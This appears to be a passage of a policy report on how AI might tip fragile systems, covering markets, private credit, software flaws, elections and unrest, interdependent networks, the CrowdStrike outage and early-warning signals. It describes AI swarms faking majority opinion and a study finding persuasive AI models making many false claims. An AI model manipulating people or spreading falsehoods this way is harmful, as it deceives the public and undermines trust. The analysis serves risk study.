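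A swarm could influence people by changing how popular an opinion looks, even if it wins no arguments. Suppose an online group has 100 members and 40 of them support a proposal. If 21 fake members join and support it too, 61 of the 121 apparent members are in favour, and the minority view looks like the majority one. If only 50 of the real members post, 20 of them in favour, 11 fakes are enough. People often take their cue from what others seem to think, so some of the real members may then change their minds and add to the effect.

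This would avoid the distribution problem, because the accounts would already be part of the audience. But the argument is still mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes full swarm capabilities as emerging, and adds that a shortage of training data in local languages may limit fully autonomous campaigns there.

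Platforms could make swarms harder to run by checking identities and looking for hidden coordination. Their incentives to do so are mixed, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue, but platforms lose that revenue if real users leave. Good detection would also have to distinguish a swarm from a genuine protest movement, whose members may suddenly start posting about the same thing.

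### When people stop believing true information

People seem to be bad at noticing when AI misleads them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of claims in the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

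Mistrust can do damage even if nobody believes a fake. Suppose 2% of leaked recordings of politicians are fake and voters can't tell which. They should still be 98% confident that a new one is genuine. If fakes become as common as genuine recordings, that confidence should fall to 50%, and a politician caught on a genuine recording can plausibly deny it. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend".

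A campaign to discredit elections can succeed without changing any votes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may even want people to discover their fakes, since exposure also spreads doubt. They worry that steady doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make people accept emergency measures such as postponing an election or rejecting its results. Romania came close to this without an AI swarm, when a court canceled a vote because of credible reports of interference.

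If anonymous posts become worthless as evidence, people may instead rely more on news outlets that put their names to a story and correct their mistakes. Conversations with AI can also persuade some people to abandon conspiracy theories. Bales's argument that bad information weakens a society's response to other emergencies is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how many people turn to better sources and how many give up on all sources.

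### How one person can stop a riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each will riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs 0 others, one needs 1, one needs 2, and so on up to 99. The person who needs 0 breaks a window. The person who needs 1 joins in, which is enough for the person who needs 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

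Now suppose the person who needed one other rioter before joining needs two instead. The first person breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot. The two crowds are almost identical, and the average number of rioters that people need before joining has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper might still describe the first crowd as an enraged mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a vandal.

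The first crowd is so fragile because each new rioter brings in exactly one more, a loop gain of 1. If one person stays out, the riot stops spreading. If there were two people at every level, changing one person's mind would not stop it.

Granovetter also considered crowds with a more realistic mix, in which most people are near the average and a few are much bolder or more cautious. If people need 25 others on average, the size of the riot depends on how much they differ. Solving his model gives these results:

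| Typical difference from the average (standard deviation) | Rioters per 100 people |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 12.3 | 100 |

The average is the same in every row. In the last row, a few more people are bold enough to start a riot than in the row before, and they draw in enough others that the whole crowd joins. A government that tracked only average anger would get no warning.

It couldn't easily measure the rest either. People may not know how they would behave in a riot, and under a repressive government they have good reason to lie. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that this is why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. A calm country may be very stable, or it may need only one bold person to set off an uprising.

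In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, a fake AI video could spread the riot by convincing everyone that a second person had joined. The two people who each need to see two others rioting would then join, and the rest would follow, adding 99 rioters in total. Schroeder and colleagues similarly suggest that AI accounts could tip groups into action from the edges of a social network, where protests often begin.

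A fake that starts a riot in one crowd would do nothing in most others, and might be unnecessary in a crowd that was about to riot anyway. Unlike the people in Granovetter's model, real people can't see everyone else, and police can arrest the first few rioters before others join. Even so, the model is a reason to expect false reports of unrest to fail many times and occasionally have an enormous effect. A long list of AI campaigns that drew little attention would therefore not rule out a later one having such an effect.

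### From lost jobs to unrest

AI might also make people more willing to protest by taking their jobs or lowering their wages. Peter Turchin, whose work Bales draws on, explains political instability with three pressures: falling living standards for ordinary people, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state that is short of money and public trust. He multiplies the three to get an index of political stress, building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone.

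If AI raised all three pressures by 20%, the index would rise by 73%. If the other two pressures still rose by 20% but tax revenue from AI-driven growth cut the pressure on the state by 20%, the index would rise by only 15%. A government that used this revenue to support displaced workers could reduce the rise further. Losing entry-level professional jobs could be especially destabilising in this theory, because educated people who can't get the careers they expected have the skills to organise a movement.

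In 2010 Turchin predicted that instability in the United States would rise over the following decade and peak around 2020. The protests and riots of 2020, and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, made the forecast look impressive. His critics doubt that general laws can explain societies as different as ancient Rome and modern America, and worry that a researcher who can choose among many indicators can find a cycle in almost any history. One successful forecast covering a whole decade can't settle the dispute. The index measures stress, but there is no agreed value at which a society breaks down.

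In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin found that countries with more unequal incomes were not significantly more likely to have a civil war. Poverty, which they took as a sign of a weak state, was a much better predictor. Inequality may still cause smaller unrest, but the step from inequality to collapse is the weakest part of the argument.

The first step, from AI to lower pay and fewer jobs, has some support. International Business Times reported in December, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), that US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. But the decline began long before chatbots. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually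 fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that it rose 2.1% over the year, near the bottom of its recent range.

Averages can hide losses in particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed jobs. Other changes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the fall. But under Turchin's theory, young people starting professional careers are the group to watch.

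Machines can cause unrest directly. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth found that when English farm workers rioted in 1830, riots were much more likely in places with threshing machines. To check that the machines were responsible, they looked at where the soil suited wheat, the crop the machines were mainly useful for, and found more riots there too. The workers were already poor and short of winter work, so this is a good example of technology adding stress to a fragile system. The riots led to harsh punishments but not to the collapse of the state.

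In a survey reported in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to harm workers and consumers and mainly benefit firms, while 33.5% expected it to complement workers' skills. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI, as well as restricting immigration. A politician could therefore turn voters' anxiety about AI into support for policies that have little to do with AI.

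Automation may already have changed an election this way. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of industrial robots had not grown in the preceding years. Trump won each state by less than a percentage point. With margins that small, robots could have decided the result by changing very few votes, but so could many other factors.

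## What the cases share and how failure spreads between systems

The table compares the five cases. In each, AI has one or more of the four roles described earlier: adding stress, supplying a trigger, removing a buffer or increasing amplification.

| Case | Threshold | Is its position known? | Why the system was fragile before AI | AI's role | Kind of evidence | Has anything tipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
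| AI traders and investors | Selling or withdrawals start to sustain themselves | Only in simulations | Too few buyers on a bad day; funds that must sell cheaply to pay leavers | Amplification, sometimes trigger | Simulation | Not in real markets; some simulated banks failed |
| Private credit and the AI boom | Forced sales cause more forced sales, or lenders stop renewing loans | No | Heavy debt, opaque loans, high interest rates | Stress, possible trigger | Events, but with AI's share unclear; argument about a larger crisis | No |
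| Software flaws | Flaws arrive faster than people can fix them, and overwork drives maintainers away | Projects could estimate it, but few publish the figures | Few maintainers, many neglected servers | Stress and trigger | Events | No, though PHP2Shell was a near miss |
| Biological weapons | Each case infects more than one other person (R above 1) | Yes, but not where a future disease would stand | Reduced monitoring, full hospitals, patchy DNA screening | Possible trigger | Experiments on uplift; expert forecasts | No |
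| Elections and unrest | The winning margin; the number of people who must act before others join | The margin, after the vote; for unrest, almost never | Close races, distrust, economic grievances | Amplification, possible trigger | Experiments on persuasion; events; argument about swarms | Not clearly; Romania annulled a vote but held a new one within six months |

The table omits the removal of buffers because none of the cases provides good evidence that AI has removed one. Such removals may be rare, or they may have gone unnoticed because nobody has yet needed the people whom AI replaced.

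### Many actors behaving alike

Systems cope better with unrelated mistakes than with the same mistake made by many actors at once. The simulated markets are the clearest example, because the models' errors were correlated, so adding traders did little to cancel them out. Software had the same weakness long before AI, since a flaw in PHP exposes a large share of the world's websites at once. In private credit, human lenders who all make the same guess about which software companies will survive AI may refuse new loans in the same year.

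Biological attacks don't need this mechanism, because one group can start an outbreak. But the mechanism could still weaken defences against them if DNA suppliers all checked orders against the same list and missed the same sequences. In politics, imitation drives riots, but there is little evidence that AI makes voters behave more alike. A popular chatbot that leaned towards one candidate could do so, though this is still hypothetical.

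### Faster than people can respond

In the simulated headline crash, the AI agents sold everything within about four minutes, and the exchange's existing trading pause never started. Software emergencies unfold over hours or days, which is enough time for a well-staffed company to respond but doesn't help when nobody maintains the server.

The other cases mostly lack this mechanism. Private credit funds limit withdrawals each quarter, and their loans fall due on known dates. Epidemics can spread faster than a health service can respond, but the speed comes from the disease. Election campaigns last for months, although a fabricated recording could appear too late for anyone to check it before the vote.

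Whether a response is too slow depends on how fast the disturbance moves, so slowing the disturbance can help as much as speeding up the response. The quarterly limit on withdrawals slows the disturbance, as did the ten-minute freeze in the simulated market.

### Work that piles up

PHP's security team had to read and reject about seven reports for every real flaw it published. When a team is already close to its limit, a little extra work causes a long delay. Contact tracers and hospital wards face the same problem in an epidemic, but AI has not yet added to their load. In the simulated markets, the traders who know the shares' true value are similarly limited in how many shares they can absorb per second.

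Private credit funds deliberately make investors queue to withdraw their money, which prevents a sudden run. Elections seem to have no comparable queue so far. AI swarms might one day overwhelm the people who moderate online platforms, but this is a forecast, and researchers have not observed it.

Software is the only case where all three mechanisms are present and AI's contribution is documented. It is also the case most connected to the others, because banks, hospitals and electoral commissions all run on software.

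### When AI steadies a system

AI steadies a system when it counters a disturbance and destabilises it when it adds to it. In the simulated markets, the same traders countered disturbances or added to them depending on whether their information was sound. The model also mattered, as DeepSeek agents sold in response to a falling price but Luna agents did not.

It also matters which step AI speeds up. Finding flaws faster gives more work to the people who fix them, while checking reports for errors reduces their work. Designing a vaccine faster helps only a little, because design is not the slow step. AI is most useful when it speeds up the slowest step, and can do harm when it adds work to that step.

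Testing its own AI in isolation isn't enough for a company to know whether that AI will tip a fragile system, as the simulated stop-loss orders showed. The company would also need to know what everyone else's AI will do in the same minute.

### Ladders tied together

The thought experiment about tied ladders comes from *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019). It starts with 100 ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, about ten fall, and the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

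Suppose someone ties the hundred ladders together, and the whole set has a 1% chance of falling. On average only one ladder now falls instead of ten, so by that measure tying them is ten times safer. But a builder who loses ten ladders can keep working with the other ninety, while losing all hundred would stop the work. If the 1% is a yearly risk, there is about a 90% chance that nothing falls for a decade, and the builder will probably conclude that tying them together was a good idea.

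Arnscheidt and colleagues explain that connections let resources flow to local shortages, which is why connected systems cope well with small shocks. This works only while some part of the system has resources to spare. In a large enough shock, the same connections spread failure from one part to another.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that people tend to blame a crisis on the particular chain of events that led to it. People then try to prevent that chain from happening again but don't address the underlying instability.

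### Networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani et al., 2009) analyzes what happens when two networks depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computer network that controls it. In the model, each power station needs one particular server, and that server needs the power station. Each station and server also has to stay connected to the main part of its own network.

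If an accident knocks out some power stations, the servers they power fail. This cuts other servers off from the main computer network, so they fail too, and the power stations that depend on them shut down. The failures pass back and forth until they stop or every station and server has failed.

A single random network with an average of k links per station falls apart when the share that survives the accident drops below 1/k. For two interdependent networks, the limit is about 2.46/k. Solving the model's equations for an average of four links gives these results:

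| Knocked out by the accident | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The top row is below 100% because a few stations, by chance, have no connection to the main network. When damage increases by one point between the last two rows, the single network loses about one more point, while the interdependent networks fall to zero.

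Hubs, which have far more connections than average, help a single network survive random failures. But in interdependent networks, a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner, as a large bank might rely on a small software supplier. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a more unequal spread of connections made these networks more likely to collapse.

The remedy is to let some parts keep working when the parts they depend on fail. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes later work in which some servers have emergency power. When enough servers have it, the system declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

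Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of 28 September 2003 to the dependence between its power and communication networks. The cascade they show on a map of Italy is a simulation on the country's real network, not a record of what failed that night. Their model leaves out repairs and partial failures. Its percentages don't apply to a real grid, although its explanation for sudden collapse might.

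### Crises that arrive together

Systems can also weaken each other without such direct links. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) argues that simultaneous crises are often more than coincidence. Stresses build up slowly in separate systems, each system fails abruptly, and the failures then combine and spread through a tightly connected world. The paper attributes this to three long-term trends: humanity's growing demands on nature, faster and denser connections, and declining diversity in technology and institutions. AI could plausibly strengthen the last two.

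Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is 2008, when the oil price rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in six months. They argue that expensive petrol helped push homeowners with long commutes into default, which lowered the value of securities backed by their mortgages. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed, trade collapsed and oil fell below $50. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. Some American mortgage lenders had already failed in 2007, so expensive oil probably added stress to a financial system already in trouble.

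The loop gain shows how a connection can make two stable systems unstable. Suppose each system has a gain of 0.5, so that on its own it doubles a disturbance. Now suppose that in each round, some of the trouble in either system also passes to the other. A disturbance of 1 in the first system then grows as follows:

| Trouble passed on per unit | Total in the first system | Total in the second system |
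|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A regulator who tested each system separately would find the same reassuring gain of 0.5 in every row. Bales's polycrisis model relies on a similar effect, in which one emergency uses up the capacity to deal with another.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues also point out that societies once recovered from disasters with help from places the disaster had not reached, and that a global crisis leaves fewer such places. They consider the objection that crises often lead to useful reforms, and reply that humanity's ability to solve its problems may or may not keep up with them. In 2008 the world's central banks did intervene in time, but it took trillions of dollars.

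### The CrowdStrike failure, step by step

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Falcon users a small update meant to detect new kinds of attack. A bug in the program that checks such updates let faulty data through, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

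CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Its smaller updates had no such delay because they were meant to keep up with attackers, and this left no time to notice a mistake. After the failure, the company promised to release the smaller updates gradually too.

Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to fix each one by hand, so a backlog built up. If an organisation had 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians who could each fix four an hour, the job would take 50 hours of non-stop work. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers running Falcon that were online was back to about 99% of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

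Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some ports and factories closed briefly. The best measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospital networks from outside to look for cyberattacks, and *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies.

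Some of these services might have failed that day anyway, but probably not many. Using one of its two methods, the team found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks. Of the hospitals flagged by the other method, 58% recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than two days. Tully and colleagues couldn't see whether staff worked around the problem, and they didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

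The hospitals, airlines and banks failed together mostly because they had installed the same program, not because they brought one another down. Their failure is therefore a better example of tied ladders than of failures passing back and forth between networks. It also wasn't tipping in the strict sense, since the computers worked again once people repaired them.

AI does not seem to have played any part. CrowdStrike describes the faulty type of update as separate from the AI that Falcon uses to detect attacks.

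### Where AI enters the chain

The closest documented chain involving AI runs from the PHP flaws to the outage at the US National Security Agency, which the director of national intelligence attributed to patching. The agency said only that a classified network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The two accounts are compatible, and there is no sign that the failure spread further.

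Any larger failure is conjecture. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how one widely used AI model could spread the same error through hundreds of applications, in fields as different as hiring and lending. Such a failure might be easier to repair than the CrowdStrike outage, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. It could also be much harder to notice, because a model that has started to misjudge loan applications may keep producing reasonable-looking answers for months, whereas a crashed computer is obvious within minutes.

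A second supplier would help only if its model made different mistakes. Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data could fail together, which fits the correlated errors in the simulated markets. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A smaller model could do more damage if hospitals or power companies had built it into their daily work. The research on networks supports this criticism, because the damage in a network depends on what relies on the part that fails.

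Such a failure would be especially harmful in payments, because almost every other business relies on them. On 16 November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions, but the bank fixed it and no wider crisis followed. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports warnings from the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board about what the most advanced AI models could do. The lack of a fallback is better documented. In a survey of 25 central banks reported in Tronco's *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026), 92% said that ways to pay offline were limited or unavailable. Offline payments would let shops keep trading during an outage, much as emergency power keeps the servers running in the network model, whether the cause was an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary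 bug.

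## Measuring how close a system is to its threshold

Anyone who knew the network model's settings could have predicted how much damage would make the two networks collapse, but nobody knows the equivalent settings for a real credit market or hospital system. If people can recognise a fragile system only after it has failed, the idea that AI tips fragile systems can't guide any decision.

### Slow recovery as a warning

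In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explained how a system's slow recovery from a disturbance could reveal that a threshold is near. Such a system is like a ball in a shallow valley, which rolls back slowly after a knock. The most direct test is to push the system slightly and time its recovery. Few people would accept this test on an economy, but everyday events disturb most systems anyway, and slow recovery changes how they fluctuate.

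Suppose a new random disturbance with a variance of 1 arrives at every step, and a fraction φ of the system's existing deviation remains at the next step. Once the fluctuations settle down, the old deviation contributes φ² times the variance and the new disturbance adds 1:

variance = φ² × variance + 1, so variance = 1/(1 − φ²)

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3, and the share of a disturbance left after five steps rises from 3% to 59%. Fluctuations should therefore become larger and more persistent near a threshold. Researchers measure persistence by autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next, which equals φ in this model.

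The ball-and-valley equation shows how much warning to expect. The table assumes small disturbances and uses a time step that makes φ = 0.5 when there is no stress.

| Share of the critical stress | Barrier remaining | φ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 52% | 33% | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 78% | 10% | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| 91% | 3% | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.94 | 8.1 |

When the barrier has lost 90% of its height, the variance has risen by only about two-thirds. The variance rises sharply only very late, when a modest shock would probably have tipped the system already.

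Measuring φ accurately is also hard. With two years of monthly readings, a system whose true φ is 0.5 could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. To detect a rise from 0.5 to 0.74 four times out of five, researchers would need roughly 160 readings at each level, which is more than 13 years of monthly data per level. AI changes much faster than that, so the method suits markets, which produce data every second, better than systems measured once a month.

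### The record in ecosystems

In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 229 studies that looked for these signals in real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Dakos and colleagues warn against taking the success rate at face value, because successes are easier to publish and most researchers already knew that their system had tipped.

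*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a whole-lake experiment that provides better evidence. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The researchers chose the pressure themselves and applied it slowly, so the conditions for detecting a warning were close to ideal.

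Early warning indicators perform much worse when nobody controls the pressure on the system. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested many indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, including records with no tipping point. Most indicators did no better than chance. A machine-learning model caught 92% of the transitions in monthly data but gave false alarms for 80% of the records without a transition.

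The lakes provided 44 records that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. At those rates, the model would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of its alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 15% expected from picking records at random.

Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more real transitions, as these results show:

| Test | Real transitions caught | False alarms |
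|---|---|---|
| Lakes, machine-learning model | 92% | 80% of records without a transition |
| Lakes, same model with rescaled data | 12% | 23% of records without a transition |
| Population collapse, sensitive alarm | Not given | Over 50% |
| Population collapse, stricter alarm | Up to 65% | About 10% |

The figures for population collapse come from *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, which studied single-celled organisms. Tracking changes in the organisms' traits as well improved the predictions, so knowing something about the particular system seems to help.

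### The record in financial crises

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, searched 115 years of daily Dow Jones prices for periods when variability was rising strongly. They found 16 such periods. Five preceded the major crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, four preceded smaller crises, and seven were false alarms. The method missed no major crash, but its timing was poor. The warning for the dot-com crash of 2000 began in December 1995, over four years early.

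Autocorrelation did not rise clearly before any of these crashes, which suggests that the market was not recovering more slowly. Larger shocks can also explain the higher variance, since doubling the size of every shock quadruples the variance, about the same effect as raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9. Guttal and colleagues conclude that growing shocks probably pushed the market over a barrier that was still in place.

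*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2019) found slower recovery before the 1987 crash, but its results for the crises of 1997, 2000 and 2008 were mixed or insignificant. The two teams disagree about 1987, but neither found reliable slowing before the later crashes.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied seven crashes in Bitcoin futures, including one in October 2025 when exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions across the crypto market within hours. Price fluctuations became more persistent before five of the crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden news about US tariffs.

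In October 2025, the warning seemed to appear in data on borrowing and orders rather than in prices, which made sense because borrowing forces traders to sell. But when Garcia Seuma ran the same analysis on the August 2024 crash, the pattern reversed. In all six crashes with suitable data, buying and selling pressure became less variable beforehand, but this pattern was too weak to warn of any individual crash.

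Evidence from other social data is thin. About 12% of the studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed were in the social sciences, including politics and finance, and none reported a failure. Given the results from markets, the absence of failures probably reflects which studies researchers publish. It can't be used to estimate how often such a signal would raise a false alarm about an election or a riot.

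### Why warnings fail

A shock large enough to throw the ball over the crest gives no warning, because the valley need not have changed beforehand. A convincing fake released two days before a vote or an early leak of a software flaw could be such a shock. Change too fast for the system to follow may also come without warning. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that in some models fluctuations even shrink as the threshold approaches, and that a genuine signal doesn't show when the change will come or how large it will be.

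Early warning signals can also appear when there is no tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce these false positives. Scheffer and colleagues note that a system also recovers more slowly from disturbances when it is near a steep change that isn't a true threshold. A hospital manager would still want that warning, but it wouldn't show that the damage would be hard to reverse.

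In finance, a reliable warning sign of a crash may stop working once traders learn about it, because they sell as soon as they see it, and this changes the pattern. AI could speed this up by finding such patterns and trading on them sooner.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Finding that most famous collapses had warning signals doesn't show that most systems with warning signals collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to assuming that a defendant is guilty because they match a witness's description. Any one innocent person may be very unlikely to match, but a large city can still contain several innocent people who do.

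One study simulated 1,000 animal populations that would die out if their numbers fell too low. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was moving towards a tipping point, yet 266 collapsed by chance. Many of those 266 showed rising variance and autocorrelation just beforehand, because an unlucky run of deaths looks like a steady decline. Someone who studied only the collapses would have taken these signals as evidence that the populations were becoming more fragile.

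Repeated experiments avoid this error because researchers also count the systems that survive. That count matters because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when most systems survive. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 systems are going to tip, and an alarm catches 65% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It raises 13 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so each alarm has a 12% chance of being right. That is six times the original 2% risk, which could justify an easy precaution such as checking the backups but would rarely justify closing a market.

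### Stress tests

A stress test doesn't require a history of collapses. Regulators describe a severe but plausible shock, and they or the banks calculate its effects. Suppose a bank has capital worth 13% of its risk-adjusted assets and must keep at least 7%. If the imagined recession lowers that by 5 points, to 8%, the bank could lose one more point before breaching the minimum. Regulators can also work backwards to find the smallest shock that would make the bank fail, which comes close to measuring its distance from the threshold.

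In its 2025 stress test, the Bank of England found that UK banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions became much worse than expected. Such a result is only as reliable as the scenario used. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, four months before the country asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Testing banks one at a time can also miss losses that arise when they all sell the same assets.

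A UK parliamentary committee urged the Bank to run stress tests specific to AI and criticised it for waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of herding, in which many AI traders make the same decision at once and deepen a market fall. It was also considering whether people could include financial stability in the goals they give AI traders.

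Herding simulations can estimate how strongly AI would amplify a shock. To judge how close a real market is to its threshold, the Bank would also need to know how many traders use similar AI and how much they control. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, planned a survey of AI use for this year. It could provide some of this information if it asks which models firms use and for what.

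### Cyber exercises and spare capacity

A cyber exercise, in which staff respond to an imagined attack, can reveal problems that a calculation would miss, such as a broken backup or a password known only to someone who is on holiday. The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

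The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. This could test part of Bales's argument about polycrisis. If authorities can handle one incident at a time but not several at once, the exercise should show which staff or systems they run out of. However, participants know about the exercise in advance, so they may perform better than they would without warning.

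The simplest approach is to measure the buffer directly. The capital benchmark for major UK banks remains 13%, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Hospitals can count staffed beds, and software projects can compare the number of reports they receive with the number they can handle.

Spare capacity also determines how quickly a system recovers. If a team can fix 100 flaws a week and usually receives 80, it clears a sudden backlog of 100 in about five weeks. If it usually receives 95, it needs about 20 weeks. Anyone who knows the team's capacity and usual workload can calculate the recovery time without years of data on fluctuations.

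Some buffers are hard to measure. A company may believe that its staff could still do a job without AI, even though nobody has tried for two years. Switching the AI off in one department for an afternoon would test this with little disruption. The case studies lack evidence on whether AI is removing buffers, and such drills could help provide it.

No measure of capacity is enough by itself, because how much capacity a system needs depends on the shock. Regulators could use capacity figures for routine monitoring, stress tests to judge whether the capacity is sufficient, and exercises to check that it exists. Statistical signals are probably most useful as a reason to look more closely.

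### Fragile in hindsight

If the only evidence that a market was fragile is that it crashed, saying "it crashed because it was fragile" only restates that it crashed. The explanation can't be tested, because if the market had survived the same shock, it could have been called resilient. Blaming AI for triggering the crash adds nothing unless there is separate evidence that the market was already fragile and that AI triggered the crash.

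A warning issued in advance can also be too vague to test. In 2015, Guttal and colleagues saw mixed signals in five stock markets and wrote that several more months of rising variability could indicate a coming crisis. They gave no probability and did not say how large a fall would count as a crisis. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable, Morningstar reported. The warning is reasonable, but neither a calm year nor a crash would show whether it was correct.

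Predictions about thresholds require a way to measure stress. Perrier does not settle on a measure for his model of dangerous AI, but suggests several, including computing power, autonomy and the strength of attacks. The Silicon Boundaries still lack numerical values. As a result, neither can yet be used to make testable predictions.

A testable prediction needs a specific system, its current spare capacity, the expected shock, a definition of failure, and a deadline. It also needs a probability and a forecast for the case without the extra pressure from AI. For example, suppose AI increases the number of valid flaw reports by 10% for six months. A team that can fix 100 flaws a week and used to receive 80 reports would receive 88, and its average delay would rise from about 8 hours to 14. If the same team used to receive 95, it would receive 104.5, and its backlog would grow by about 117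 over the six months. Someone could predict, with 80% confidence, that most teams that start at 95 reports a week will have over 100 flaws waiting by the deadline, and that few that start at 80 will.

If both groups of teams coped equally well or equally badly, the prediction would be wrong, and spare capacity would be a poor measure of fragility. One correct prediction would prove little, but over many predictions, about 80% of those made with 80% confidence should come true.

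Researchers could try this on past data from the CrowdStrike failure. The same faulty update hit hundreds of US hospitals in one morning, but some recovered much faster than others. If researchers could find records of each hospital's technical staff and backup systems from before that day, they could test whether those records predict which hospitals were slow to recover.

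## How much risk to attribute to AI at the margin

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. The estimate can depend on whether "without it" means without any AI, without one company's models or without the newest release.

### A small push towards an unknown limit

Suppose a system has withstood 80 units of stress, and its breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 100. AI adds 2 units, a tenth of that range, so the chance that AI breaks the system is 10%. If a failure would cost $100 billion, the expected loss from the added stress is $10 billion.

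If the breaking point could lie anywhere from 80 to 1,000, the same 2 units would have only a 0.2% chance of breaking the system, and the expected loss would be about $220 million. A small increase can therefore cause a large expected loss only when the system is already close to its breaking point.

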